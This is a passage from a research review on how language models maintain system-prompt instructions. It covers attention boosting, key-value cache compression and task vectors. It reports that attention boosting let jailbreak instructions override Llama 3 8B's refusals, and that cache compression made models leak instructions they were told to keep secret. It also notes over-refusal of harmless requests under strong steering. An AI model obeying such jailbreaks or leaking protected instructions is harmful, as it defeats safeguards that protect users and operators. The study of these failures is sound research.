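For the first test, researchers can train a classifier to detect the instruction from hidden states at later tokens. Detecting it would not be enough to show proactive control, because Gong's classifier found information that the models barely used in their answers.

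The second test is the most direct, because it corresponds to turning down the late meeting. Researchers can put the same conversation after two different instructions and compare how the model processes it. They then need to show that any difference affects the model's later behaviour, for instance by swapping the conversation's stored vectors between the two versions and checking whether the behaviour changes with them.

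The third test blocks attention to the instruction's own tokens and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged. If the behaviour continues, the instruction may have influenced it through later tokens whose cache entries already carry information from the instruction. If the behaviour stops, the model was depending on direct attention to the instruction. A model that has already written several sentences in French may continue in French simply because the text is French, so the test works better with an instruction that has not yet affected the text, such as one to end the reply with a particular word. Even a model that depends on direct attention isn't necessarily reactive, because it might attend to the instruction at every token and prepare accordingly.

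For the fourth test, researchers can compare moments when the instruction opposes the model's habit with moments when the two agree. They should measure how much the instruction changes the model's processing or output, since Xiang found that attention weights alone are misleading about how information flows. They also need cases in which the topic recalls the instruction but no habit opposes it. The results would point to conflict if the instruction has a stronger influence only when a habit opposes it, and to association if its influence is equally strong with or without that opposition.

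## Re-reading the instruction at each token

If a model re-reads its instruction in the system prompt each time it writes a token, anything that weakens its access to the system prompt should also make it follow the instruction less reliably. Researchers first looked for this effect in long conversations. More recently, they have tested it directly by strengthening, removing or blocking a model's access to its instructions.

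### Drift between two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, one as the user and one as the assistant, each with its own system prompt. The assistant might be told "Always reply in French" and the user to express lots of joy. To measure how well the assistant followed its prompt in a given round, the researchers replaced the user's message in that round with a test question, such as what the assistant would do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the assistant's answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

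The researchers wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, covering the language to speak, the character to play, the format of answers, facts to remember and multiple-choice responses. They ran 200 conversations between two chatbots, using random pairs of these prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B, which Meta released in 2023, followed its system prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually began following the other chatbot's instructions, which were never in its context, so it could pick them up only from how the other chatbot wrote. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 kept to its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10 per cent. Both models are far weaker than today's, so these results show that drift can happen but don't measure how much current models drift.

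Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. In 12 conversations, they tracked how much of one head's attention went to the system prompt while a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, wrote the assistant's replies. This share stayed almost level within each reply and dropped sharply between replies.

They explain this pattern with a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward networks. In it, the vectors for tokens the model writes stay close to the narrow region occupied by the system prompt's vectors, so a reply draws little attention away from the system prompt. A user's message can add vectors from well outside that region. But the argument for user messages treats them as random vectors, which real messages are not.

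Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements show "merely the co-occurrence" of drift and falling attention. The evidence for a causal link is weaker still because they tracked attention in a single head of LLaMA2-7B but measured drift in two other models. Other changes that come with a longer conversation could also cause drift. By the eighth round, the context contains many examples of the other chatbot's style, which a model might imitate even if its attention to the system prompt had never fallen.

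### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution alone should cause some fall in attention. Suppose a system prompt has *P* tokens, *t* more tokens have followed it, and each prompt token gets *w* times as much weight as each later one. The prompt's share of attention is then

share = *wP* / (*wP* + *t*)

With uniform attention, *w* is 1. For a prompt of 500 tokens, the shares are:

| Tokens after the prompt | Uniform attention | Prompt tokens weighted 100 times more |
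|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 99% |
| 4,500 | 10% | 92% |
| 49,500 | 1% | 50% |
| 999,500 | 0.05% | 5% |

A model can easily produce a hundredfold preference. Because softmax is exponential, a token gets 100 times the weight of another if its score is higher by ln 100, or about 4.6. To keep the prompt's share constant in a conversation ten times as long, the model only has to raise the difference by about another 2.3. A head that has learned to pick out instructions can therefore offset dilution even as a conversation grows much longer.

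It can't do so forever if the scores can differ by only a limited amount. Xiang proves that, under this and one other condition, the prompt's influence on later hidden states must eventually shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. But this result applies only when *t* is much greater than *P*e^Δ, where Δ depends on how far apart the scores can be. With a 500-token prompt and a Δ of 4.6, that means conversations much longer than 50,000 tokens. Xiang found that in trained networks the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths tested.

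The attention head that Li and colleagues measured was evidently selective, because the system prompt's share of its attention barely changed during a reply. If the head had attended equally to every token, the share of a 500-token prompt followed by 1,500 tokens of conversation would have fallen from 25 to 20 per cent over a 500-token reply. Training can also increase the preference for instructions. After Meta trained LLaMA2-7B further with human feedback, the model gave more attention to the system prompt than the version without this training, though its attention still declined.

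### What attention weights leave out

A more basic objection to this evidence is that an attention weight is a poor measure of how much information a token supplies, because a head passes on the weight multiplied by the token's value vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, which is less than the 0.2 contributed by a token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4.

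The first token in the context is the clearest example. *BOS Summary* (2026) points out that later tokens often give it substantial attention, although it can attend only to itself and so cannot contain information about the prompt that follows. Because a system prompt sits at the start of the context, some of the attention that appears to go to the instruction may go to this first token instead. The decline that Li and colleagues measured could then partly be a decline in attention to a token that contains no information about the instruction.

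This is a good reason not to infer the cause of drift from attention weights, but it is a much weaker objection to experiments that change a model's access to the instruction and then measure its behaviour.

### Turning up attention to the instruction

Li and colleagues made a first attempt with a method they call split-softmax. If a head gives the system prompt a share π of its attention, the method raises that share to

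new share = π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1

and scales down the other weights so that the total is still one. When *k* is 0.5, a share of 25 per cent becomes 50 per cent, and a share of 4 per cent becomes 20 per cent, so the smallest shares grow by the largest factor.

They compared split-softmax with two alternatives. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods improved LLaMA2-chat-70B's adherence to the system prompt, and all three lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax gave equal or better adherence on average. But repeating the prompt worked better late in the conversation, and this comparison used only five of the 100 system prompts.

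Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, intervene only when attention to the instruction falls below a target, usually 10 per cent. Their method, SpotLight, then changes the score of every instruction token:

new score = old score + ln(target share / current share)

If the current share is 2 per cent, this multiplies the instruction tokens' weights by five before softmax rescales them, and the share rises to about 9 per cent. In seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, SpotLight increased the proportion of prompts for which the model followed every instruction. For example, the proportion rose from 42 to 51 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 49 to 55 per cent for Qwen2.5 72B.

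Over conversations of five turns, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2 per cent without SpotLight and 9.3 per cent with it. Simply repeating the instructions at every turn limited the fall to around 5 per cent. In a similar example from *Drift No More?* (2025), LLaMA-3.1-8B had begun to exceed a word limit but returned to it as soon as a reminder restated the original constraints.

A simpler method adds the same constant to the attention scores of all instruction tokens, in every head and layer. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) named this method InstABoost and tested it on 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. On the jailbreaking tasks, success means the instruction gets the model to comply with a harmful request.

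| Success rate by type of task | Instruction alone | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 86.0% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Jailbreaking | 0.0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Answering questions | 62.5% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The jailbreaking result is the most striking, because the instruction was in the context all along but had no effect until the researchers increased the model's attention to it. That increase was enough to overcome a strong trained habit of refusing. It also poses a risk, since anyone who controls the attention boost can choose which instruction the model follows.

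Too much attention to the instruction does harm because it leaves less for other tokens. When Llama 3 8B was told to express sadness and asked how it would define art, with a high SpotLight target it expressed deep sadness and ignored the question. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, a higher target made models better at refusing harmful requests but also led them to refuse harmless ones that looked similar. This resembles the brittleness that Braver attributes to proactive control.

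These experiments show that attention to the instruction can change behaviour. They are weaker evidence that falling attention causes drift, because extra attention seems to help whether or not dilution has reduced it. SpotLight and InstABoost also help in single exchanges, where little text has accumulated and dilution can't be the main problem. Xiang tried a boost that grew with the logarithm of the distance from the prompt, which should counteract dilution specifically. In conversations of several turns, it improved adherence no more than a constant boost of the same average size, and it made models more likely to echo the wording of the instruction.

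These methods also don't isolate what happens as the model writes its reply, because they increase attention to the instruction at earlier tokens too. These include the tokens of the user's message, which may then carry more information about the instruction to later tokens. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that steering only one layer of Llama 3.1 8B often made it follow instructions less well than no intervention did, while steering every head in every layer worked best.

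### Deleting the instruction from the cache

Removing an instruction's stored vectors is a harsher test. Engineers do something like this to save memory when they discard some of the keys and values in the key-value cache. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B with five methods of choosing what to discard.

Each system prompt contained a "defence", which told the model not to reveal its instructions, and a "directive", which gave it a rule to follow in its answers. The researchers discarded some of the system prompt's entries, then either made an ordinary request or asked the model to repeat its instructions.

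When the defence came first, the models still followed the directive well after losing a large share of the cache entries, but began to reveal it when asked. At the highest compression levels they revealed less again, because too little of the directive remained to repeat. The compression methods with the worst leaks had discarded far more of the defence than of the directive. When the directive came first, the models soon stopped following it.

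Chen and colleagues then protected the entries for the words that tell the model not to disclose its instructions and to reply that it can't assist. They discarded other entries instead, so the cache was no larger. The models leaked much less and followed the directive almost as well. Discarding an equal proportion of each part also helped in most cases, but not if a method discards the wrong entries. K-Norm already discarded nearly equal proportions, yet the models followed both parts less well because it discarded entries that mattered.

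When the defence came before the directive, the directive's tokens could have absorbed some of it, but evidently not enough to keep the model from revealing its instructions. This is good evidence that models depend on the instruction's own entries. But the researchers deleted these entries before the user's message arrived, so the tokens of the message and the reply couldn't absorb any information from them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model still needs the entries once a conversation is under way.

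Some methods also discard entries while the model is writing. *Random Attention* (2026) proposes a method that always keeps the prompt and discards other entries at random, and notes that in nearly all the methods it compares, the prompt has to compete for space. With one of those methods, a model could lose an instruction halfway through a long answer. A user could easily mistake this for instruction drift, but boosting attention to the instruction would not help.

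### Blocking attention from one layer upwards

Researchers can also leave the instruction in the cache and stop the model from attending to it in some layers. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) did this in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* with four small models translating between English and French. The context contained worked examples and, in some versions, a written instruction. The researchers blocked attention to this material from a chosen layer to the top of the network, and repeated the test for each starting layer.

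When the block started in the lowest layers, the models could hardly translate. In the middle layers, starting the block one layer higher sometimes improved the translations by more than 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a reference translation. After that, the starting layer made little difference. LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, reached this plateau at about layer 14 when translating into English and layer 18 when translating into French.

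The upper layers of LLaMA-7B still used the sentence being translated after they had stopped needing the instruction and examples. Sia and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to that sentence too. Wherever the block started, the model translated worse than it did without one.

The experiment shows where in the network the model takes in the instruction, but not whether it reads the instruction once and remembers it or re-reads it at each token. Layers are stages in the processing of a single token, so when attention to the instruction is blocked from layer 18 upwards, the lower layers can still attend to it for every word of the translation.

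*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for short sequences of tokens that make a 32-layer model switch language. Removing a trigger's cache entries in every layer stopped the switch, but removing them in only the late layers had no effect, because the model had already copied the information into the current token's hidden state by layer 17.

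### Which tokens need access

To test whether the model needs the instruction while it is replying, researchers have to block access to it by token, not by layer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to this test in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They took a 20-billion-parameter model and a version of it with further training in mathematics, then trained 256 vectors that made the first model behave like the second when placed in its system message. The main change was that it questioned and checked its intermediate results more often. The vectors closed 87 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions.

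The researchers then controlled which tokens could attend to the vectors. When only the response tokens could, 80 per cent of the improvement remained, compared with 33 per cent when only the input tokens could. The model therefore relied mainly on attending to the vectors during the response, and much less on information the input tokens had already taken from them. The figures total more than 100 per cent, so the two routes must partly duplicate each other.

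This is the best evidence for re-reading, but learned vectors may not work like written instructions. When Zhang and colleagues told the model in words to check and verify its work, the instructions closed at most 2.1 per cent of the gap.

Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, used an automatic method to improve an instruction, written in ordinary language, that told Gemma 2 2B how to label online comments. Most of the gain came from the model listing its labels in the required order rather than choosing better labels. When the researchers blocked attention to the improved instruction, performance fell back to the level of the original instruction, so the gain in following the format depended on access to the improved instruction's tokens.

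Blocking attention can still mislead about how the instruction reaches the output. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes an experiment on questions about images that blocked only the final token's attention to the question. The tokens between the question and the answer had already copied some of the question's content, so the block measured only what direct reading added to those copies. Some of the 80 per cent that Zhang and colleagues report may also come from indirect reading. A response token that has attended to the vectors leaves its own keys and values in the cache, and later response tokens can attend to those without reading the vectors themselves.

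A model that can access its instruction at every token may not use it equally at each one. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested this for tasks that a model infers from examples in its context. The researchers inserted the hidden state from one token into a separate run of the model without the examples, and the model performed the task only when that hidden state came from certain key tokens. Yet a classifier could identify the task from hidden states throughout the context. The model seems to represent which task it is doing throughout the context, but to assemble the information needed to perform it only at particular points. That timing is closer to reactive control than constant access to the instruction would suggest, unless the continuous representation is already affecting how the model processes the tokens in between.

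## Passing the instruction forward and preparing for later tokens

The vectors that a model stores for a conversation may carry information from the system prompt. Later tokens can then receive the instruction's influence by relay, attending to these vectors instead of the instruction's own words. If that influence lasts and changes what the model does, relay would be the closest thing in a transformer to a maintained goal.

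### Two prompts, one passage

Xiang also used the comparison of two prompts followed by the same human-written passage to measure how long a prompt's influence lasts. Because the passage was identical in both runs, any difference between the hidden states at a given token had to come from the prompt. If the models had written their own continuations, the texts would soon have diverged, and a difference might have reflected only the different words.

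There were 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds: a sentence with and without one word replaced, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Xiang followed each pair with eight different passages and averaged over them, to isolate the part of the difference that did not depend on the passage. This part shrank roughly as a power of the number of tokens *t* since the prompt:

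difference ∝ *t*^(−α)

A larger α means faster fading. When α is 1, a tenth of the difference remains after ten times as many tokens, which is what dilution alone would eventually produce under uniform attention. When α is 0.6, a quarter remains after ten times as many tokens and 6 per cent after a hundred times as many. These are the exponents for Pythia-160m, a research model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers:

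| Layer | α before training | α after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The deeper layers of three larger trained models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, gave similar values, mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. The difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as the difference made by changing a single word (0.70 and 0.69 in layer 11 after training). A bigger change to the prompt therefore made a bigger difference at the start, but that difference didn't last longer.

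Training makes the prompt fade faster. The passages were unrelated to the prompts, so retaining the prompt would not have helped a model predict them. An instruction that bears on every reply might last longer. The models had also only been pretrained, and Xiang notes that a model trained on dialogue may lose its system prompt at a different rate.

The averaging also causes some of the fading. In the deeper layers of the trained model, the overall size of the difference fell more slowly, with exponents of 0.52 to 0.57, but its direction depended increasingly on the passage. Some information about the prompt had therefore mixed with the content that followed it.

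### Separating relay from direct reading

Relay can't happen in the first layer, because the passage's tokens enter the network with identical vectors in both runs. Once the first layer has let them attend to different prompts, their vectors differ, and in the second layer later tokens can absorb this difference from them. Xiang's proof that a prompt's influence must eventually fade follows the difference δ from layer to layer. For the *i*-th token after a prompt of *P* tokens,

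δ at layer *l* ≤ K₁ × (δ at the same token, one layer down) + K₂ × (average δ over the passage so far, one layer down) + K₃ × *P*/*i*

The second term is relay. The third is direct reading, which shrinks as the passage grows because of dilution. K₁, K₂ and K₃ depend only on the model. Applying the inequality to all *L* layers gives the theorem:

δ after *t* tokens ≤ C × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1) / *t*

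Each layer after the first can contribute one more logarithmic factor, but logarithms grow so slowly that relay can only delay the fading, not prevent it. The bound is very loose: in the lower layers of the trained model, it becomes informative only when the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. It also compares two prompts followed by the same text, so it doesn't rule out a prompt having a lasting influence through the text the model writes.

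Xiang split the measured differences into a part that each token took directly from the prompt and a part relayed through earlier tokens of the passage. About 1,000 tokens after the prompt, the relayed part made up 73 per cent of the squared difference in layer 2 of the untrained model and 97 per cent in its top layers. After training, it made up 41 per cent in layer 2 and 50 to 56 per cent in the layers above.

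The direct and relayed parts partly cancel, so "about half" doesn't cleanly measure how much a trained model depends on relay. In the deeper layers, the direct part faded with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relayed part with about 0.2, while their sum faded with about 0.6. A sum can shrink faster than both of its parts only if they partly cancel. For example, if direct reading contributed +5 and relay −4, the total would be 1, and neither part would be half of it. Some cancellation is unavoidable because attention weights sum to one, so any attention that leaves the prompt must go to the passage. Xiang regards only the total as reliable for fully trained models.

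Relay changed early in training. After 128 training steps, the exponents were still close to those of a random network. By step 512, or about a billion tokens, α in the top layer had risen from 0.41 to 0.68, and the relayed part, which had hardly faded before training, was fading with an exponent of 0.38. An untrained network relays information indiscriminately, and training seems to make relay more selective, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it preserves the relay of instructions.

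### Cancelling dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew:

new score = old score + *s* × ln(tokens so far / prompt length)

When *s* is 1 and the text is ten times as long as the prompt, every prompt token gets ten times its usual weight before softmax rescales the total. This exactly offsets dilution if attention is uniform. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. Higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well.

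| Strength *s* | α with prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | α with placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The exponents are for layer 11 of the trained model. Boosting the prompt slowed the fading far more than the placebo did, so general disruption to the model can't explain the result. When Xiang fitted the boost separately to each attention head, the fading stopped or reversed slightly, but perplexity more than doubled. Without dilution, then, the prompt would not fade as it does in these models.

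The placebo also slowed the fading a little. Xiang attributes this to relay, since the first tokens of the passage already carried some information from the prompt, and boosting them passed more of it on.

### Told to answer only in French

Hidden states can differ without visibly affecting behaviour, so Xiang also tested two small instruction-tuned models with a system prompt telling them to answer only in French. In one test, each model had to write 2,048 tokens in a single reply. The 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed entirely in French in 31 per cent of its replies without a boost and in 94 per cent with a boost of *s* = 0.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so in 84 per cent without a boost and in 94 to 100 per cent with various boosts. Much of the later text was filler, because the models had to keep writing after their stories had ended.

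In the other test, which is closer to ordinary use, a user writing in English asked the larger model for a new chapter of a story in each of eight turns. Without a boost, the share of French fell from 90 per cent in the first turn to between 81 and 87 per cent afterwards, and 25 of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. Boosts that grew with the length of the text raised the number of conversations that did so to 27 or 29, depending on their strength, and constant boosts of the same average size raised it to 27 or 28. A gain of two to four conversations out of 32 could easily be due to chance.

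If these gains are real, they support the view that direct reading helps a model follow its instruction, since all the boosts strengthen direct reading. They don't show how much the model also relied on relay. The French in the model's earlier chapters may also have helped.

### What survives in the text

Xiang examined this last possibility separately. Small models wrote freely after one of two prompts, and a simple classifier predicted which prompt a model had received, using only word counts from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still detect the prompt's language, with an accuracy of 81 per cent for one model and 84 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test covered only three scenes, with 32 continuations for each prompt.

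Language had no such advantage when the same passage followed both prompts. In the hidden states, the difference between an English and a French prompt faded almost as fast as the effect of changing a word. The language therefore persisted through the text itself, because the prompt made the first few words likely to be French and those words made further French likely.

This keeps the behaviour going, but it is a poor substitute for keeping the goal. A person asked to speak French at dinner might forget the request within minutes and still speak French all evening because the conversation was already in French. If someone then asked her a question in English, she might answer in English, whereas someone who remembered the request would not. The text also preserves mistakes as readily as correct behaviour. In Xiang's experiment, one of the models switched language in between 4 and 11 of the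 32 continuations for each scene, mostly to Chinese, and after a switch the recent text favours the new language.

The text provides no such help with an instruction to end the reply with a particular word. That instruction can keep influencing the reply only if the model reads it directly at later tokens or if earlier tokens pass forward information beyond the words themselves.

### A whole task in one vector

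Relay spreads information over many tokens, but a model can also gather a whole task into a single vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) found that a model working out a task from a few examples in its prompt often behaves as if it had compressed the examples into one "task vector", which then controls how it handles the next question. Researchers extract this vector by copying the hidden state at the last token before the answer, usually from a middle layer. To test it, they paste it over the hidden state at the same point in a prompt with no examples and see whether the model performs the task.

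Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, their method works like this:

1. Give the model many prompts with correct examples, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer illustrate the task and the model does much worse.
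3. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. Do this for every head.
4. Add together the average outputs of the heads that helped most. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add the vector to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way up the network.

In an example from *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), a vector extracted from prompts such as "hot: cold, fast: slow" makes a model complete the bare prompt "good:" with "bad".

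Todd and colleagues tested this on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when it had examples. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they built each vector from 10 of its 448 heads. When the prompt had no examples, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, and that of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. The vectors worked when added in the early or middle layers but lost most of their effect in the late ones. They therefore seem to trigger a procedure that later layers carry out, and do not contain the answer, so in that respect they resemble a goal more than a prepared response.

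*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector forms as a weighted sum of the examples before it. If so, written instructions might need a different mechanism, because they contain no examples to combine. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". With no instruction in the prompt, these vectors raised the best models' accuracy from below 20 to above 50 per cent. They worked much better in models trained further after pretraining, which fits the idea that models learn to follow instructions at that stage.

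The models mostly used different heads for instructions than for examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, seven were shared in Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only four in those with 8 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well. A model may therefore represent the same task differently depending on how the user specifies it.

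### Whether the task vector lasts

These transplants show that a compact vector can make a model follow an instruction whose words are absent, but not that the model keeps such a vector active until it is needed. When Todd and colleagues tested function vectors in ordinary sentences, they added the vector again at every new token, so the model didn't have to maintain it.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tested how much of an answer a single transplanted vector could support, mainly in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. For some tasks that repeated one operation, such as giving the opposites of three words, one vector at the start was enough for the whole answer, but for others its effect faded after the first word. When the answer required several different operations, the vector supported only the first. The vectors for later operations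 formed at the commas just before the model had to perform them, although transplanting only those vectors did not fully restore the ability.

Task vectors became more effective as the prompt included more examples, so they draw on earlier context. But the model formed a new one just before each answer. Between answers, a classifier can still detect a trace of the task, which the paper calls "inert". This trace resembles the activity-silent memory that some neuroscientists propose. The paper speculates that models learn to form a task representation only when they need it because doing so earlier would waste capacity.

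The task may still be active between answers, because the method transplants one hidden state from one layer and would miss a task represented across several tokens or layers. On two counting tasks, for instance, it recovered less than half of the models' accuracy, even though the models had clearly learned from the examples. Partial transplants from other tokens also worked in some cases. Even so, the paper's practical advice is to restore the task where one part of the work ends and another begins, rather than assume that the model holds a steady representation of it.

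### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Language models are pretrained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why they would compute anything at one token for use at a later one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why earlier hidden states contain information useful for later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes information it doesn't need for the current token because that information may be useful later. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the information that helps the model predict the current token also happens to help with later ones.

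Pre-caching can arise because training reduces the total error across all positions. An error at token 50 can therefore change how the model learns to process token 10, if token 50 attended to it. Wu and colleagues prevented this with a method called myopic training, in which the computation at each position is trained only on the error in that position's own prediction. The myopia gap is how much worse the resulting model predicts than a normally trained one.

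They first built an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *xₙ* and a switch *zₙ*, which is on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0). The correct output is

*yₙ* = *zₙ* × [sin(10*xₙ*₋₁) + … + sin(10*xₙ*₋₁₀)] + (1 − *zₙ*) × *xₙ*

When the switch is off, the model repeats the current number. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are hard for a two-layer network to compute all at once. The model does better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it in case it is needed.

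Ordinary training produced this strategy even when *p* was 0.01, which gave each sine a 90 per cent chance of never being used. The ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A transformer can therefore learn to prepare for an event that usually doesn't happen. But this model learned during training to prepare for every number it saw, and no instruction in its context told it what to expect.

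The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use any earlier tokens scored 5.33. Pre-caching accounted for only about 6 per cent of the benefit of context, and breadcrumbs could explain the rest. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues consider pre-caching no longer negligible at that scale. All these models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about preparation over a long conversation.

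*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions may also run at others where it isn't. Information about an instruction could therefore appear in hidden states long before it is relevant, even if the model isn't preparing to use it later.

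Their experiments support both sides of the debate. When they trained tiny models on children's stories, myopic training raised the prediction error from 2.53 to 3.29, so pre-caching mattered a great deal, though not for simple grammar. In Gemma 2 2B, a much larger model, they removed one feature at a time from a token's hidden state and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features with mostly later effects were less useful for predicting words up to five tokens beyond the next one. They should have been the most useful if pre-caching explains why words several tokens ahead can be predicted from hidden states. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

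It is strong evidence about where short-range predictions come from, but keeping an instruction is a different problem. An instruction to answer in French affects nearly every word, so breadcrumbs are enough to spread it. The model uses the instruction to predict each token, which leaves a trace of it for the next. An instruction to end the reply with a particular word does not help predict the opening sentence, so if the opening tokens carry it, the likely reason is pre-caching or circuit sharing. Experiments on maintenance should therefore include instructions that matter only later in the reply, but most of the evidence so far concerns instructions that affect nearly every word.

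### How far ahead a model prepares

The task seems to determine how far ahead a model prepares. For *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small models about the size of the smallest GPT-3. They compressed the prompt's hidden states into a code, did the same for the final hidden state behind each later token, and measured how much information the codes shared. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

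The result was different for a path-finding task. The prompt listed connected pairs of points in random order, and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. On short routes, the model's processing of the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate point than with the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may have worked backwards from the goal, as a person might.

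Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model chose one correct route, its earlier hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct route as with the decoy for short routes, and 1.45 times as much for long ones. The model had apparently worked out more than it wrote. But this doesn't show that the model used what it had worked out, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution against treating shared information as a direct measure of planning.

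TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude in 2025 as it wrote two rhyming lines. The first line ended with "grab it". By the line break, words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active in the model, and Claude then built the second line to end with "rabbit".

A researcher on the project gives a smaller example in a discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have settled on a word that starts with a vowel. This planning improves prediction of the very next token, so next-token training would reward it even without pre-caching. The rhyme may work in a similar way, since the first words of a line are easier to choose well if its ending is already settled.

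### A planned word is not a maintained rule

The rhyme is good evidence that a model's processing can be shaped by a future event before it arrives, a central feature of proactive control. The words before "rabbit" had to lead up to it, much as the woman who keeps the milk in mind turns down a late meeting. Attention at the moment of the rhyme could not alone have shaped those words, because they were already written.

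But "rabbit" is an output, and the instruction is the rule that the lines should rhyme. Once Claude has chosen the word, it could finish the line without using the rule again. Similarly, we can't tell from errors on the AX-CPT whether a person maintained a goal or only prepared a button press. A plan is also finished once the model carries it out, whereas a system prompt has to apply again in the next reply, often to a request nobody could have foreseen.

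Some instructions may need little advance preparation. Anthropic reports that when Claude answers questions in different languages, it partly works with concepts that the languages share, then translates the result into the language of the question. If an instruction to use French acts mainly at that last step, a model could follow it perfectly even if the instruction shaped nothing earlier.

Researchers could test whether later tokens carry the rhyming rule or only the planned word. They would let the model plan to use "rabbit", suppress that word, and block all further attention to the request for a rhyme. If the model still produced another rhyme, the tokens written since the request must have carried the rule as well as the word.

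## Tests of cognitive control given to language models

Researchers also study control in language models by giving them the tasks that psychologists give people and comparing the errors. Models often give the habitual answer when the instruction calls for a different one. It is hard to tell from their answers whether a model failed to keep the instruction active, failed to retrieve it, or had it available and still answered from habit.

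### Stroop errors in 54 models

The largest comparison, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026), gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 models whose weights anyone can download, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. In the Stroop task, a written label replaced the ink colour, and the model had to give the label and ignore the word.

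| Stroop task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when word and colour agree | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Accuracy when they conflict | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Answers with the word itself when they conflict | 37.6% | 4.2% |

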